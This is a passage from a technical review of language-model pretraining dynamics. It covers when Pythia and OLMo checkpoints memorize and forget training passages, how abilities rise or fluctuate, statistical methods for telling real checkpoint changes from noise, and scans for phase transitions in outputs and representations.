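| 123,000 | 0.945 | 0.918 | 0.943 | 0.916 |

If a checkpoint can reproduce a passage, the final model probably can too, but a passage the checkpoint can't reproduce may well become extractable later. A developer who put sensitive text at the start of the data and tested the model at step 22,500 would miss about half of what the final model memorized. An earlier draft of the paper reported much higher recall because of an error in the analysis code, so older accounts of this work can overstate how much of the final memorization an early checkpoint reveals.

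The low early recall is surprising because every passage in the test had appeared in training by step 22,500, yet the 6.9B model became able to reproduce about half of its final list only after that. The standard Pile contains repeated text, so the model may have seen more copies later. It may also have become better at completing templates. Huang and colleagues found evidence that how far the model has been trained also matters. They continued training Pythia checkpoints from steps 1,000, 10,000 and 80,000, inserting new passages into the data at fixed intervals. After the same number of repetitions, later checkpoints could reproduce longer stretches, even when the tokens had been shuffled into nonsense.

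Precision and recall together give the length of a checkpoint's list of memorized passages relative to the final list. For the 6.9B model, the list was 56% as long as the final one at step 22,500 and 97% as long at step 123,000. Over the last 20,000 steps, 5.5% of the passages dropped off the list, but enough new ones were added that it grew by about 3%.

A smaller model doesn't reliably predict which passages a larger one will memorize. The finished 1.4B model could reproduce only 55% of the passages memorized by the 12B model. *Position*, a 2026 paper calling for more research on training dynamics, finds that repetition and recency don't fully explain memorization, so it still lists predicting individual memorized passages as an open problem.

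### How long one exposure lasts

Extractability doesn't show how much a model learned from a passage, because the model might have predicted the text well without training on it. *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* addresses this with difference-in-differences, a method that economists use to estimate the effect of a policy. It compares the improvement on passages the model trained on with the improvement on passages it never saw, over the same period:

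$$\hat\tau_{g,c}=\bigl[\bar Y_c(g)-\bar Y_{g-1}(g)\bigr]-\bigl[\bar Y_c(\infty)-\bar Y_{g-1}(\infty)\bigr].$$

Here $\bar Y_c(g)$ is the average log-likelihood, at checkpoint $c$, of passages that the model trained on in period $g$. The symbol $\infty$ marks passages that it never trained on, and $g-1$ is the last checkpoint before the exposure. Suppose the average log-likelihood rises from −4,900 to −4,850 nats for the trained passages and from −4,900 to −4,860 for the unseen ones. The estimated effect of training on the passages is then 10 nats, and the other 40 are general improvement. The estimate is sound if both groups would have improved equally without the exposure and the exposure had no effect before it happened.

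The study applied this method to the Pythia models trained on the Pile without near-duplicates, sampling 100 passages from each 1,000-step period. The main analysis stops at step 95,000, before the models start to see the same documents again. The average effect at the first checkpoint after exposure was strongest early in training and roughly followed the learning rate. The 70M model had no detectable effect beyond that checkpoint. In larger models the effect was stronger and lasted longer. It shrank at first, then levelled off after about 25,000 steps.

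At step 95,000, text from many earlier periods of training had an effect too small to distinguish from zero, and text from the most recent periods had the largest effect. The study suggests that a high learning rate makes the model memorize new passages more strongly but also forget more of the older ones, while a low learning rate does less of both. Text from the end of a run may therefore have a larger effect because little training follows it. The study attributes its disagreement with the Pythia paper about the effect of a passage's position in training to different measures and statistics. Log-likelihood can reveal an effect too small to make a passage extractable.

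The effect of a single exposure fades quickly at first. Bordt and Pawelczyk replaced individual training batches of OLMo 2 1B with other text of the same kind and used the original model, which never saw the inserted text, for comparison. The loss on an inserted batch dropped sharply, reached its lowest point about 25 steps after the exposure, and then rose back to the original model's level. They suspect that the delay comes from momentum, the part of the optimizer that carries earlier gradients into later updates.

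Huang and colleagues saw the same delay when they trained Pythia models once on new passages at step 80,000. The length of text the models could reproduce peaked 25 to 100 steps later. Even at that peak, with 128 sequences in a batch, the 6.9B model reproduced an average of only 12 tokens, and the standard test requires 32. The reproduced length fell as the batch grew, and Pythia's real batches hold 1,024 sequences.

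Repeating a passage strengthens memorization, but the effect fades once the repetition stops. *Hubble* (2025) introduces a suite of models for studying memorization, with known passages inserted into their training data. For passages inserted 256 times, the measures of memorization rose as the model saw more copies, peaked when it had seen them all, and then declined. Models that received their insertions only early in training also scored lower on memorization tests at the end than models that received them late. This is real forgetting, since the measures include a continuous log-likelihood and the experimenters controlled when the model saw each passage.

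### Why repeated text erodes

In *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) investigated why some passages need so much repetition when others apparently don't. They studied Pythia models with 160 million to 6.9 billion weights, again trained on a version of the Pile that has no near-duplicates but still contains many repeated strings. For each model they chose 64 passages that the finished model can reproduce: 32 "recited" passages, whose 32-token continuation occurs more than five times in the data, and 32 "recollected" ones, whose continuation occurs at most five times. They added two control groups of the same size, with matching frequencies, that the finished model can't reproduce. They excluded computer code and passages that repeat themselves.

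Their method splits the change in a passage's loss during one training step into contributions from different parts of the weight update. Each training sequence in the batch contributes a part, as do momentum and weight decay. For passage $x$ and part $\rho$ of the update, written $u^{\rho}$, the contribution is

$$\mathcal{I}^{\rho}(x)=-\,\lVert\Phi(x)\rVert\;\lVert u^{\rho}\rVert\;\cos\bigl(\Phi(x),u^{\rho}\bigr).$$

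$\Phi(x)$ is the gradient of the passage's loss, averaged along the straight line between the weights before and after the step. This averaging makes the contributions add up exactly to the change in loss. The three factors are:

- **Sensitivity**, $\lVert\Phi(x)\rVert$: how strongly the passage's loss reacts when the weights move.
- **Update size**, $\lVert u^{\rho}\rVert$: how far this part of the update moves the weights.
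- **Alignment**, the cosine: how well the movement matches the direction that would lower the passage's loss. It runs from 1 to −1, and a value near zero means that the movement leaves the loss almost unchanged.

Suppose a passage has a sensitivity of 20 and each update has a size of 0.001. If a repetition of the passage produces an update with an alignment of 0.3, that update lowers the passage's loss by 0.006 nats. An update with an alignment of −0.1 raises the loss by 0.002 nats, so three such updates would undo the repetition.

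The published Pythia checkpoints don't include the optimizer's internal state, so Eichin and colleagues could not split up the actual training updates. Instead, they simulated one update at each checkpoint, using a batch from the end of the training data with the chosen passages added. They left out momentum and estimated the optimizer's scaling of each weight's update from 256 other sequences. Their figures therefore describe the effect of one more exposure at a given checkpoint, not of past exposures.

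In Pythia-1B, sensitivity and update size followed similar trends in all the groups, though recited passages had the highest sensitivity and lowest update size on average. The groups differed more clearly in alignment:

| Group | Alignment with an update from the passage itself | Alignment with updates from other training text |
|---|---|---|
| Recited | 0.3 to 0.4 | Negative from step 256, and more so until the end |
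| Recollected | About 0.25 | Near zero |
| Controls | About 0.18 | Near zero |

Other training text keeps raising the loss on recited passages, so the model forgets them unless they recur in training. Weight decay also erodes them throughout training. The damage is concentrated in the lowest four layers, and the loss on memorized passages is also most sensitive to those layers. Recollected passages seem to lie in directions that other updates barely affect. The erosion was weaker in larger models, which fits the longer-lasting effects that *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* found in them.

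The explanation for the recollected passages is less certain. Their loss was already lower than the controls' by step 1,000, when the model had seen only about 1% of its data. A passage with five copies scattered at random would have had about a 5% chance of appearing by then, so the low loss can't mostly come from training on these passages. Many of them may instead be templates or variants of common text, like the rare passages that Huang and colleagues examined. Ordinary training text would keep reinforcing the patterns behind them, which could also explain why training on that text doesn't erode the recollected passages.

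Pythia-1B learned most of the individual tokens early. By step 10,000, it gave the highest probability to the correct token for more than 80% of the tokens in the memorized passages, almost double the share in the controls. Complete passages became extractable much later, almost half of them by about the middle of the run. This delay is expected because extraction requires every token to be correct. At 80% per token, with independent errors, the model would reproduce a whole passage less than 0.1% of the time. Eichin and colleagues found that the influences they measured mostly stabilized by about step 20,000, and they conclude that later training largely refines and maintains existing memories.

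They tested this in two ways. First, they used the same quantities, together with the loss, to predict which of the 128 passages the finished 1B model would reproduce. Accuracy was 90.6% at step 10,000 and 96.1% at step 40,000, compared with 84.4% for the loss alone at step 10,000. Half of these passages were memorized by design, but few passages in a real training set are memorized, so the same method would produce many more false positives there. Second, they scored individual weights by how much they had contributed to memorization up to a given checkpoint, and set the highest-scoring ones in the finished model to zero. When the scores used only checkpoints up to step 2,000, zeroing about one in 5,000 of the weights outside the embeddings made nearly all the passages unextractable. This is good evidence that weights important for memorization early in training still matter at the end,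 but it doesn't show that each passage is stored in a separate place in the model.

### How much late turnover is real loss

Extractability can change without any training. Eichin and colleagues took their passages from the lists that Biderman, Prashanth and colleagues had published, but could not reproduce 10–20% of them exactly with the same models. Only a small fraction of tokens differed, which they attributed to small numerical differences in hardware and software. If errors are independent, a disagreement on 0.3% to 0.7% of tokens is enough to cause this many failures. The share of passages that failed to reproduce is larger than the 5.5% that Pythia-6.9B lost over its last 20,000 steps. Biderman, Prashanth and colleagues presumably tested all their checkpoints with the same software, so their own measurements should be more consistent. But if rounding errors can push a passage over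 the threshold, a small weight update can too.

The timing of the losses also suggests that many are temporary. If the 6.9B model permanently lost 5.5% of its list every 20,000 steps, it would lose about 29% between steps 22,500 and 143,000, but it lost only 8.1%. The share missing from the final list is 5.5% for the checkpoint 20,000 steps before the end, 8.5% for the one 40,000 steps before and about 9% for the one 60,000 steps before, and it doesn't rise for earlier checkpoints. Passages near the threshold would produce this pattern if they kept crossing it in both directions. A permanent loss of 1.4% every 20,000 steps would account for the whole 8.1%. At that rate, only about a quarter of the late losses would be lasting, and the rest would be threshold crossings.

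That estimate assumes that a model is equally likely to retain every passage on a checkpoint's list, which probably isn't true. The passages a model can reproduce early are likely to be the easiest, and it could lose weakly memorized ones at a higher rate. The comparison across model sizes supports this. The finished 12B model can reproduce 95.6% of the passages that the 70M model memorized, but only 94.3% of those that it could itself reproduce at step 123,000. Passages that only a large model can reproduce are therefore more likely than easy ones to be lost from one checkpoint to the next.

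Choosing passages because a model can reproduce them at one checkpoint can also create apparent forgetting. In the experiment by Bordt and Pawelczyk, the share of the 1,000 chosen passages that the original OLMo model could reproduce peaked at step 90,000, the checkpoint they had used to choose them. Some passages had qualified only because they happened to be above the threshold then, so other checkpoints were bound to do worse. Researchers can address this by choosing passages from the training data without looking at the model's output and, as with any pass-or-fail score, tracking the loss as well.

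A model is most likely to forget a passage permanently when copies of it stop appearing in the training data, as in the *Hubble* experiments. Pythia's data is shuffled, so copies of common text keep appearing until the end of training. OLMo switches to a different data mix for mid-training, which might leave out some passages. If so, that switch would be a better place to look for permanent forgetting than the last steps of a Pythia run.

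## Abilities gained and lost during pretraining

Tests of ability, such as arithmetic problems and multiple-choice exams, are the most familiar way to compare checkpoints. Most abilities that researchers have tracked develop early in training, while the loss is still falling quickly. The best evidence of a later change comes from the larger Pythia models, whose arithmetic accuracy on common numbers pulled ahead of their accuracy on uncommon ones over tens of thousands of steps. The studies sampled few checkpoints and often used small tests, so they can't show whether abilities also come and go between neighbouring checkpoints late in training.

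### Arithmetic with common and uncommon numbers

Biderman and colleagues tested whether Pythia models answer questions more accurately when the terms in them occurred often in the training text. Two of the three tasks were addition and multiplication, with questions such as "What is 24 times 18?". The first number ran from 0 to 99 and the second from 1 to 50. For each first number, they averaged accuracy over its 50 questions and counted how often the number occurred in the text the checkpoint had trained on so far. The third task was TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, for which they counted how often the people, places and things in a question and its answer occurred together. The arithmetic prompts contained 0, 4 or 16 worked examples, and the TriviaQA prompts contained 4.

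They report a "phase change" after step 65,000, 45% of the way through training. From then on, models with 2.8 billion or more weights showed a correlation between accuracy and frequency that earlier checkpoints and smaller models largely lacked. For multiplication, they also measured a gap, which is the accuracy on the most frequent tenth of first numbers minus the accuracy on the least frequent tenth. With four worked examples, the gap in percentage points was:

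| Step | 160M | 1B | 2.8B | 12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13,000 | 2.8 | 7.8 | 12.6 | 13.2 |
| 39,000 | 7.0 | 11.8 | 33.6 | 29.0 |
| 65,000 | 4.0 | 12.8 | 34.4 | 47.0 |
| 91,000 | 11.2 | 11.0 | 46.4 | 58.0 |
| 117,000 | 4.0 | 11.0 | 66.6 | 72.4 |
| 143,000 | 8.6 | 12.8 | 66.0 | 75.6 |

After step 65,000, the gap grew by about 30 points in both larger models, far more than noise would produce, though it hardly grew between the last two checkpoints. Each tenth contains 500 questions, and the gap in the 160M model, which varied between 3 and 11 points with no trend, gives an idea of the chance variation. The gap had already reached about 30 points in both larger models by step 39,000, so the table doesn't support a sudden start at step 65,000. The six checkpoints are 26,000 steps apart, too far to show how fast any of the changes happened.

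The effect also depends on the prompt. Without worked examples, the gap in the 2.8B model stayed between 4 and 11 points for the whole run, while in the 12B model it grew from 5 to 42 points. So the late change in the 2.8B model was in its performance with worked examples.

It's less clear that the models came to rely more on frequency. A model that gets nearly every question wrong can't have a large gap between its accuracy on common and rare numbers, so a gap will open as soon as it starts to get the easy questions right. Common numbers such as 1, 2 and 10 are also easy to multiply by, and the comparison doesn't separate frequency from ease. The score also gives no partial credit, so the probabilities of correct answers could have depended on frequency long before accuracy did. This would explain why the small models, which rarely got the arithmetic right, showed little correlation.

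These Pythia models were trained on text without near-duplicates, and their second pass through the data began at about step 99,000. Between steps 91,000 and 117,000, around the time the text began to repeat, the gap grew by 20 points in the 2.8B model and 14 points in the 12B model. Biderman and colleagues found no sign that the second pass harmed benchmark scores, but they didn't test whether it contributed to this increase. Running the same test on the other set of Pythia models, which were trained without repeating data, would help settle this.

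### Predictions that follow word statistics

Another approach is to measure how much of a model's behaviour simple statistics can explain at each point in training. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (Michaelov, Levy and Bergen, 2025) does this for 1,418 checkpoints from Pythia models of 14 million to 12 billion weights, publicly available GPT-2 models, and 18 small models trained for the study. Some of the 18 are Mamba and RWKV models, which are not transformers. Michaelov, Levy and Bergen tested the checkpoints on 77,999 words in web sentences that none of the models had trained on.

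They compared the probability that a model gave each word with three simpler quantities:

- **Frequency**: how often the word occurs in the training text.
- **5-gram probability**: how often the word follows the four words before it. For "fence" after "leaned against the garden", they divided the count of the five-word sequence by the count of the first four words. If the sequence never occurred, they dropped the first word, tried again and multiplied the result by 0.4, continuing if necessary until only "fence" was left.
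- **Semantic similarity**: how close the word's meaning is to the average meaning of the words before it, according to a separate program that represents word meanings as lists of numbers.

With $U$, $F$ and $S$ for these quantities (the first two as logarithms), they fitted at each checkpoint

$$\log p_{\text{model}}(w)\approx\beta_0+\beta_1U(w)+\beta_2F(w)+\beta_3S(w).$$

The coefficients changed in the same order in every model. The weight on frequency rose first, and when it peaked, a model mostly gave common words high probability whatever the context. Then the weight on frequency fell and the weight on the 5-gram probability rose. After that, all the coefficients began to settle. The correlation with semantic similarity appeared early and lasted throughout training.

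At the early peak of frequency, the three quantities explained 86% to 98% of the variation in the models' log-probabilities, depending on the model. That share then fell sharply. It levelled off in models with fewer than about 500 million weights and stayed above 50% even in the largest. It fell furthest in the largest Pythia models, which were also pulling ahead of smaller ones on benchmarks at that stage, so their predictions probably came to depend on cues that word counts don't capture.

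The results are good evidence that pretraining follows a regular course. Models with different seeds were almost indistinguishable, and from step 80 onwards the predictions of any two of the 18 small models had a correlation of at least 0.93, even between models of the three different designs. The task of predicting text therefore seems to matter more than the model's design or seed.

Michaelov and colleagues' results are much weaker evidence about late training than about early training. For Pythia, they used 20 checkpoints, mostly at powers of two or doublings of 1,000 steps, and only those at steps 128,000 and 143,000 came after step 64,000. A skill that affects a hundred words would also barely change a fit to 78,000 ordinary words. At step 256,000 of 400,000, a single checkpoint of one of the GPT-2 models was far out of line with the other seeds. This could be due to a faulty file or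 a brief instability in training, so the checkpoint needs to be compared with its neighbours before it counts as a change in ability.

### Less like human readers

A model can also get worse by one measure because it is getting better at predicting text. People take longer to read a word when it is hard to predict, so psychologists use language models to estimate how long readers will spend on each word. The estimate depends on the word's surprisal, which is the same quantity as its loss. Aoyama and Wilcox (2025), in *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition*, measured how well this works at different points in training. They predicted reading times from basic features of each word, then added the model's surprisal and recorded how much the fit improved:

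$$\Delta\mathrm{LL}=\mathrm{LL}_{\text{with surprisal}}-\mathrm{LL}_{\text{without}}.$$

LL is the log-likelihood of the reading times, so a larger difference means that the model better predicts how people read. The reading times came from three eye-tracking datasets and one experiment in which readers pressed a key to reveal each word.

Pythia models' ability to predict human reading times peaked at about 2 billion training tokens, or roughly step 1,000, and then declined although the loss kept falling. Earlier researchers had suspected that the peak depended on reaching 2 billion tokens. Aoyama and Wilcox instead linked it to the early period when attention heads specialize, with some starting to follow grammatical relations between words and others, called induction heads, starting to continue repeated patterns. To test the two explanations, Aoyama and Wilcox trained small GPT-2 models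 with different batch sizes, which changed how many tokens a model needed before its heads specialized. The peak shifted with the timing of specialization on every dataset except MECO, an eye-tracking collection with known errors.

In the first of two interventions, they switched off heads one at a time in trained models to see whether removing the specialized ones would improve the fit to human reading. They computed 200 correlations between how specialized a head was and the effect of removing it, across five models, five checkpoints and four datasets. Some looked strong, including one of 0.7 in Pythia-70M, but none remained significant after they corrected for multiple comparisons.

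The other intervention changed training itself. They trained two-layer GPT-2 models with a penalty on the attention that each word $x_i$ pays to the words it relates to grammatically, written $D(x_i)$:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{next token}}+\lambda\sum_i\sum_{x_j\in D(x_i)}\alpha(x_i,x_j).$$

Here $\alpha$ is the attention weight and $\lambda$, set to 0.001 or 0.01, controls the strength of the penalty. A second version penalized the attention pattern of induction heads. After 10 billion tokens, the models with the grammatical penalty generally predicted reading times better than the unpenalized model. On the key-press data, their fit levelled off or kept improving while the unpenalized model's declined. Penalizing induction gave mixed results, and the fit of many of the models still declined somewhat.

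This supports the idea that specialization changes what later training does to the model, but the penalty also made models worse at grammar tests, and penalizing induction made them worse at using context. The penalized models may have stayed closer to human readers partly because they lacked abilities that make a model better than people at predicting rare words. The timing is a bigger limitation for conclusions about late training, because the turn came less than 1% of the way through a Pythia run and the penalized models trained on only 10 billion tokens, about 3% of a Pythia run's total. The study shows that an ability can decline while the loss improves, but not that a new decline begins once the loss is flat.

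### The order in which skills appear

Liu and colleagues tracked a much wider range of skills, using 91 simple tasks. Copying appeared first, followed by simple operations on letters and words, then finding facts in a passage and working out what a pronoun refers to. Logic, general knowledge and arithmetic with several steps tended to come later. Some tasks combined two others, such as turning "run" into "running" and then putting it in capitals. In 54 of 76 cases, the combined task reached the accuracy threshold no earlier than either of its parts. In three cases, all involving naming a first letter, it reached the threshold before both parts. These exceptions may be due to the tests, because the basic first-letter task uses phrases such as "the cat went up the tree" and the combined ones use single words.

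Models also agreed on this order with other fixed accuracy thresholds. The average rank correlation between models was 0.86 with a threshold of 50%, and 0.79 with a threshold of 80% that a model had to pass at three checkpoints in a row. With thresholds relative to each model's own best score, the average was only about 0.5, and the lowest correlation between two models was 0.08. A weak model may reach half of its best score early without being able to do the task.

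Many of the tests are tiny, so the dates are uncertain. Each of the three logic tasks has 12 questions, so a model must get ten right to pass the 80% mark. A model whose true accuracy is 70% would do so about a quarter of the time. If its answers varied independently between checkpoints, it would have a 77% chance of passing at least once in five attempts, and the skill would then be dated too early. Requiring three passes in a row mostly fixes this, and the skills still appeared in the same order under that rule, so the general pattern is probably right even if individual dates are wrong. The accuracy curves of Pythia-12B and OLMo 2 13B were less stable than the others', but with tests this small, it's hard to know whether their abilities fluctuated.

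Liu and colleagues also predicted how accuracy on a combined task would develop, without testing the model on it during training. They recorded the model's internal activity while it answered each kind of question, and estimated the new task's accuracy curve from the curves of tasks with similar activity. The predictions explained 68% to 84% of the variation on average, depending on the model. The researchers smoothed the curves first, which largely averaged out any sudden drops or recoveries, so the predictions describe only the broad rise of a skill.

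Shirin Abkenar and colleagues tested one of the simplest skills, choosing the right form of a word, in Pythia and Olmo 3. They gave each model the start of a sentence, such as "I love", and compared the probabilities of "books." and "book." Across 32 such prompts, Pythia models began to assign higher probability to the right forms by about 100 million training tokens, and the gap levelled off between 1 and 10 billion. By then, both families gave the right form roughly 30 to 35 times the probability of the wrong one.

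Shirin Abkenar and colleagues also tracked how close each word's embedding, the list of numbers that represents it inside the model, was to its final value. The embeddings kept changing long after the models had learned the forms of words, and settled after about 100 billion tokens in Pythia and 2 trillion in Olmo 3. The researchers conclude that models learn the forms of words before their meanings. But a word's embedding has to approach its final value by the end of any run, whatever the model has learned about the word. In both families, the embeddings settled about a third of the way through training, although Olmo 3 had processed about twenty times as many tokens by then. The timing may therefore depend partly on the length of the run and its learning rate schedule.

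Results on single prompts are much less reliable. Pythia-6.9B preferred "Smiles indicate happy" to "Smiles indicate happiness", although the 1B and 12B models got it right. The study suggests that medium-sized models absorb more casual web text, but all Pythia sizes trained on the same text. With one prompt and one seed per size, chance is a simpler explanation.

The spacing of the checkpoints limits what any of these studies can say about late training:

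| Study | Pythia checkpoints per model | Spacing late in training | Size of test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biderman and colleagues | 6 | 26,000 steps | 500 questions per frequency group |
| Michaelov and colleagues | 20 | 15,000 to 64,000 steps | 77,999 words |
| Liu and colleagues | about 20 | about 20 billion tokens, or 9,500 steps | 5 to 1,000 questions per task |
| Shirin Abkenar and colleagues | 27 | 10,000 steps | 32 prompts |

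Every study tested at most one in nine of the public late Pythia checkpoints, so a model could lose an ability and recover it between two tested checkpoints. Liu's study also followed the OLMo models only through the first trillion tokens, which is a quarter of pretraining for the 1B model. Shirin Abkenar's team used the most closely spaced checkpoints, five from the end of Olmo 3's main stage that were no more than 1,000 steps apart. The model's preference for correct word forms had levelled off by then, but that skill had been stable for most of the run.

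### Telling a change from noise

Using every checkpoint would not be enough without a larger or better-designed test. If a model's true accuracy is $p$ and the test has $n$ questions, the standard error of its score is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

A checkpoint that scores 60% on 1,000 questions has a standard error of about 1.5 points. If two checkpoints answered different sets of 1,000 questions, the standard error of the difference would be 2.2 points, so a gain of 2 points would be weak evidence of improvement. Even models of very different sizes can be hard to tell apart this way. On ARC-Challenge, a set of hard science questions, the fully trained Pythia-6.9B scored 31.3% and the 12B model 31.8%, each with a standard error of 1.4 points. The predictions of neighbouring late checkpoints are much more alike than those of two models of different sizes.

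Researchers can do better by giving both checkpoints the same questions and comparing the answers one by one. Suppose both score 60%, but not on the same questions:

| | Right at later checkpoint | Wrong at later checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Right at earlier checkpoint | 573 | 27 |
| Wrong at earlier checkpoint | 27 | 373 |

The two scores are equal, but 54 answers have changed, 27 from right to wrong and 27 from wrong to right. Two checkpoints that both score 60% on 1,000 questions could differ on anywhere from none to 800 of them, and would differ on about 480 if their answers were unrelated. Equal scores are therefore weak evidence that a model has kept the same abilities.

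Counting flips also gives a more sensitive test of whether the score has changed than comparing two separate scores. If neither checkpoint is better, each flip is equally likely to be a gain or a loss, so the standard error of the difference is the square root of the number of flips, divided by the number of questions. For 54 flips it is 0.7 points, a third of what it would be if the checkpoints had answered separate sets of questions. A gain of 2 points, from 37 answers gained and 17 lost, would be 2.7 standard errors from zero.

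None of the four studies in the table of spacings reports how many answers flip between neighbouring checkpoints, but the KL measurements by Kishino and colleagues allow a rough estimate. Between late Pythia neighbours, the loss on a passage of about 240 tokens typically changes by 3.9 nats after subtracting the average change, or about 0.25 nats per token if the changes on different tokens are independent. For a question with two possible one-token answers, the margin is the log-probability of the right answer minus that of the wrong one. The margin would shift by about 0.36 nats, and the answer flips if the margin crosses zero. If margins vary across questions with a standard deviation of 2 nats and 60% of them are positive, about 5% of the answers would flip. The 54 in the example comes from this estimate.

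The standard deviation of 2 nats is a guess. The true rate would be lower if most margins were large and higher if answers were several tokens long. The closest measured figure is for memorization. Over the last 20,000 steps, Pythia-6.9B lost 5.5% of the passages it had memorized and gained slightly more. That gap is much longer and the test is different, but the result also suggests that a steady total can include a fair amount of turnover.

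A flipped answer can reflect a real difference between two checkpoints but not a lasting change in ability. Most of the difference in predictions between neighbouring late checkpoints seems to be fluctuation that later training replaces, so many of the flipped answers should flip back. If flips follow the same pattern as the KL divergence in Pythia-1.4B, a gap ten times as long should raise their number by only about a quarter, from 54 to roughly 70. If the model had lost an ability lastingly, the same questions would stay wrong at checkpoint after checkpoint. Comparing the average score of five checkpoints before a suspected change with the average of five after it would smooth out much of the fluctuation.

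The subjects of the flipped questions also matter. If the 27 lost answers are spread over many subjects, the model was probably nearly undecided on those questions. If 25 of them are about subtraction, the model may have lost one skill and gained another. Researchers need to decide how to group questions before looking at the results, because almost any 27 questions have something in common. The components behind a skill can also change without any flips, for example when attention heads exchange roles, and two checkpoints with equal scores may respond differently to further training.

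A researcher who compares many checkpoints needs a stricter threshold for counting a change as real. If no ability changed in the second half of the 16 Pythia runs, a threshold of two standard errors would still flag about 55 of the roughly 1,100 pairs of neighbouring checkpoints on each benchmark. Keeping the chance of any false alarm near 5% would require a threshold of about four standard errors, which is a change of 3 points in the example with 54 flips.

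A jump in a test score can be statistically significant without showing a change in ability. On WSC, a test of about 100 questions about what a pronoun refers to, five of the eight finished Pythia models, ranging from 70M to 6.9B parameters, scored exactly 36.5%, while the 410M model scored 56.7%. The five models most likely got identical scores because they gave the same answer to every question. If there are only two possible answers, a checkpoint that switched from always giving one to always giving the other would jump from 36.5% to 63.5% without learning anything about pronouns. Counting how often a model gives each answer would reveal this.

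Biderman and colleagues measured gender bias as the share of sentence pairs in which a model gives the stereotyped version a higher probability. This share fluctuated noisily during training, and they could not tell whether the models' bias was changing or the test was unreliable. Comparing the results for each pair at neighbouring checkpoints would be a good first step towards finding out.

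## Abrupt changes found by scanning whole training runs, and false alarms

A benchmark shows changes only in the skill it tests. To find unexpected changes, researchers compute one general quantity at every checkpoint, such as the mix of texts the model generates or the shape of its internal activity, and look for steps where it changes quickly. The largest changes these scans find come very early in training. Later jumps are harder to interpret, because some last for a single checkpoint and others come from a faulty file, an unstable run or a planned change to the training recipe.

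### Comparing the text on either side of a step

Physicists have statistical methods for finding the point where a material changes state without deciding in advance what to measure. Arnold, Schäfer and colleagues (2024), in *Phase Transitions in the Output Distribution of Large Language Models*, adapted one of these methods to text. For each point midway between two checkpoints, they take the $L$ checkpoints before it and the $L$ after it, generate many short texts with each, and calculate how well an ideal judge could tell which side a text came from:

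$$D=\frac{1}{2L}\sum_{i\in\{\text{before},\,\text{after}\}}\;\sum_{t\in i}\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim P_t}\!\left[\,2\,\frac{P_i(x)}{P_{\text{before}}(x)+P_{\text{after}}(x)}-1\right].$$

Here $P_t(x)$ is the probability that checkpoint $t$ gives to text $x$, and $P_{\text{before}}$ and $P_{\text{after}}$ are averages of $P_t$ over the checkpoints on each side. The fraction is the judge's confidence in the correct side. $D$ is 0 if both sides produce the same mix of texts and 1 if they have no texts in common.

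Suppose a model answers a prompt with either "yes" or "no", and the chance of "yes" falls from 60% to 40% between two checkpoints. With $L=1$, $D$ is 0.04. If the same fall happens in ten equal steps, $D$ is about 0.0004 at each step, so a sudden change stands out from slow drift.

The method also works when something other than training time varies, which let Arnold and colleagues test it on a case with a known answer. They gave a chat version of Mistral 7B the prompt "T is larger than 42. True or False?" with different whole numbers for T, and $D$ peaked at 42. When the prompt was just a number, all the Pythia models had a peak between 2020 and 2021, probably because Pythia's tokenizer encodes numbers just below 2021 as one token and numbers from 2021 up as two. A peak shows that the output changed, but not why.

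To study changes over training, they used Pythia checkpoints 1,000 steps apart and generated 1,536 ten-token texts for each prompt at each checkpoint. Twenty prompts were random excerpts from web pages, and seven were as general as possible, such as "I", "!" and an empty prompt. They also applied the measure to the weights by comparing histograms of the values in each layer's QKV matrix, which determines what the attention heads look for and what they copy.

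With six checkpoints on each side, the largest peak was at the start of training. The weights also had smaller peaks at about step 20,000 in layer 5, step 40,000 in layer 3, and steps 50,000 and 80,000 in layer 4. The layer 5 peak matches the jump that Conjecture saw at about the same step in the same kind of matrix. For both kinds of prompt, the generated text had only one later peak, at about step 80,000. Arnold and colleagues suggest it may be related to the change in layer 4 at around the same time.

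This is the best candidate for a sudden change in the second half of a Pythia run, but it may not have lasted. With one checkpoint on each side, the average over the seven short prompts peaked near steps 20,000, 40,000 and 80,000. Each time, the output changed sharply at a single checkpoint and returned close to its earlier state at the next. Arnold and colleagues confirmed this by comparing the checkpoints on either side of the outlier, and concluded that these peaks do not separate two lasting phases.

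A wider window reduces an outlier's effect on the score but doesn't remove it. A checkpoint that shared no texts with its neighbours would score 1 with $L=1$ and about 0.09 with $L=6$, so some of the peak at step 80,000 could come from the outlier there. Comparing a group of checkpoints well before step 80,000 with a group well after it would help to show whether the change lasted.

Sampling noise probably doesn't explain the outliers, because the error bars for single prompts were almost negligible. A brief disturbance in training or a defective file could have produced them, among other causes. Arnold and colleagues leave open whether the outliers are related to the changes in the weights. Some other peaks appeared for only some prompts, which they take as a sign that the model learns different behaviours at different times. That is plausible, but seven prompts across 143 checkpoints give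 about 1,000 comparisons, so it would be more convincing if the same prompt peaked at the same step in a second run.

Wang, Tang and Qi (2026), in *Measuring Structured Predictability in Neural Training Dynamics*, tested whether the recent movement of weights predicts their later movement. One measure is the share of weights whose change over the last 1,000 steps has the same sign as their change over the next 5,000. Unrelated movements would agree half the time. In Pythia-70M's large weight matrices, agreement fell below half at one stage of the run, so the weights tended to reverse direction. This fits Wilam's finding that successive updates increasingly cancel out, but it is not evidence that the model's behaviour changed.

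### Phases in the geometry of representations

At each layer, a transformer represents the text so far as a long list of numbers, which is a point in a space with hundreds or thousands of dimensions. Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, collected the final-layer point for the last token of many web texts and measured how evenly the points spread across directions. If $p_i$ is the share of the variance along direction $i$, their effective rank is

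$$\text{RankMe}=\exp\Bigl(-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i\Bigr).$$

If the variance is spread evenly over 100 directions, the effective rank is 100. If one direction has half the variance and the rest is spread evenly over the other 99, the effective rank is about 20.

In both OLMo 2 and Pythia, the loss fell almost steadily while the effective rank fell, rose and fell again. The rank first fell sharply while the learning rate was rising, when the models produced repetitive text. It then grew two- to threefold in a phase that Li and colleagues call entropy-seeking, as the models' predictions increasingly matched the frequencies of short word sequences in the training text. In the final phase, called compression-seeking, the variance became concentrated in fewer directions again. Accuracy on the general-knowledge questions of TriviaQA rose during this phase, even though the match with word-sequence frequencies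 had stopped improving.

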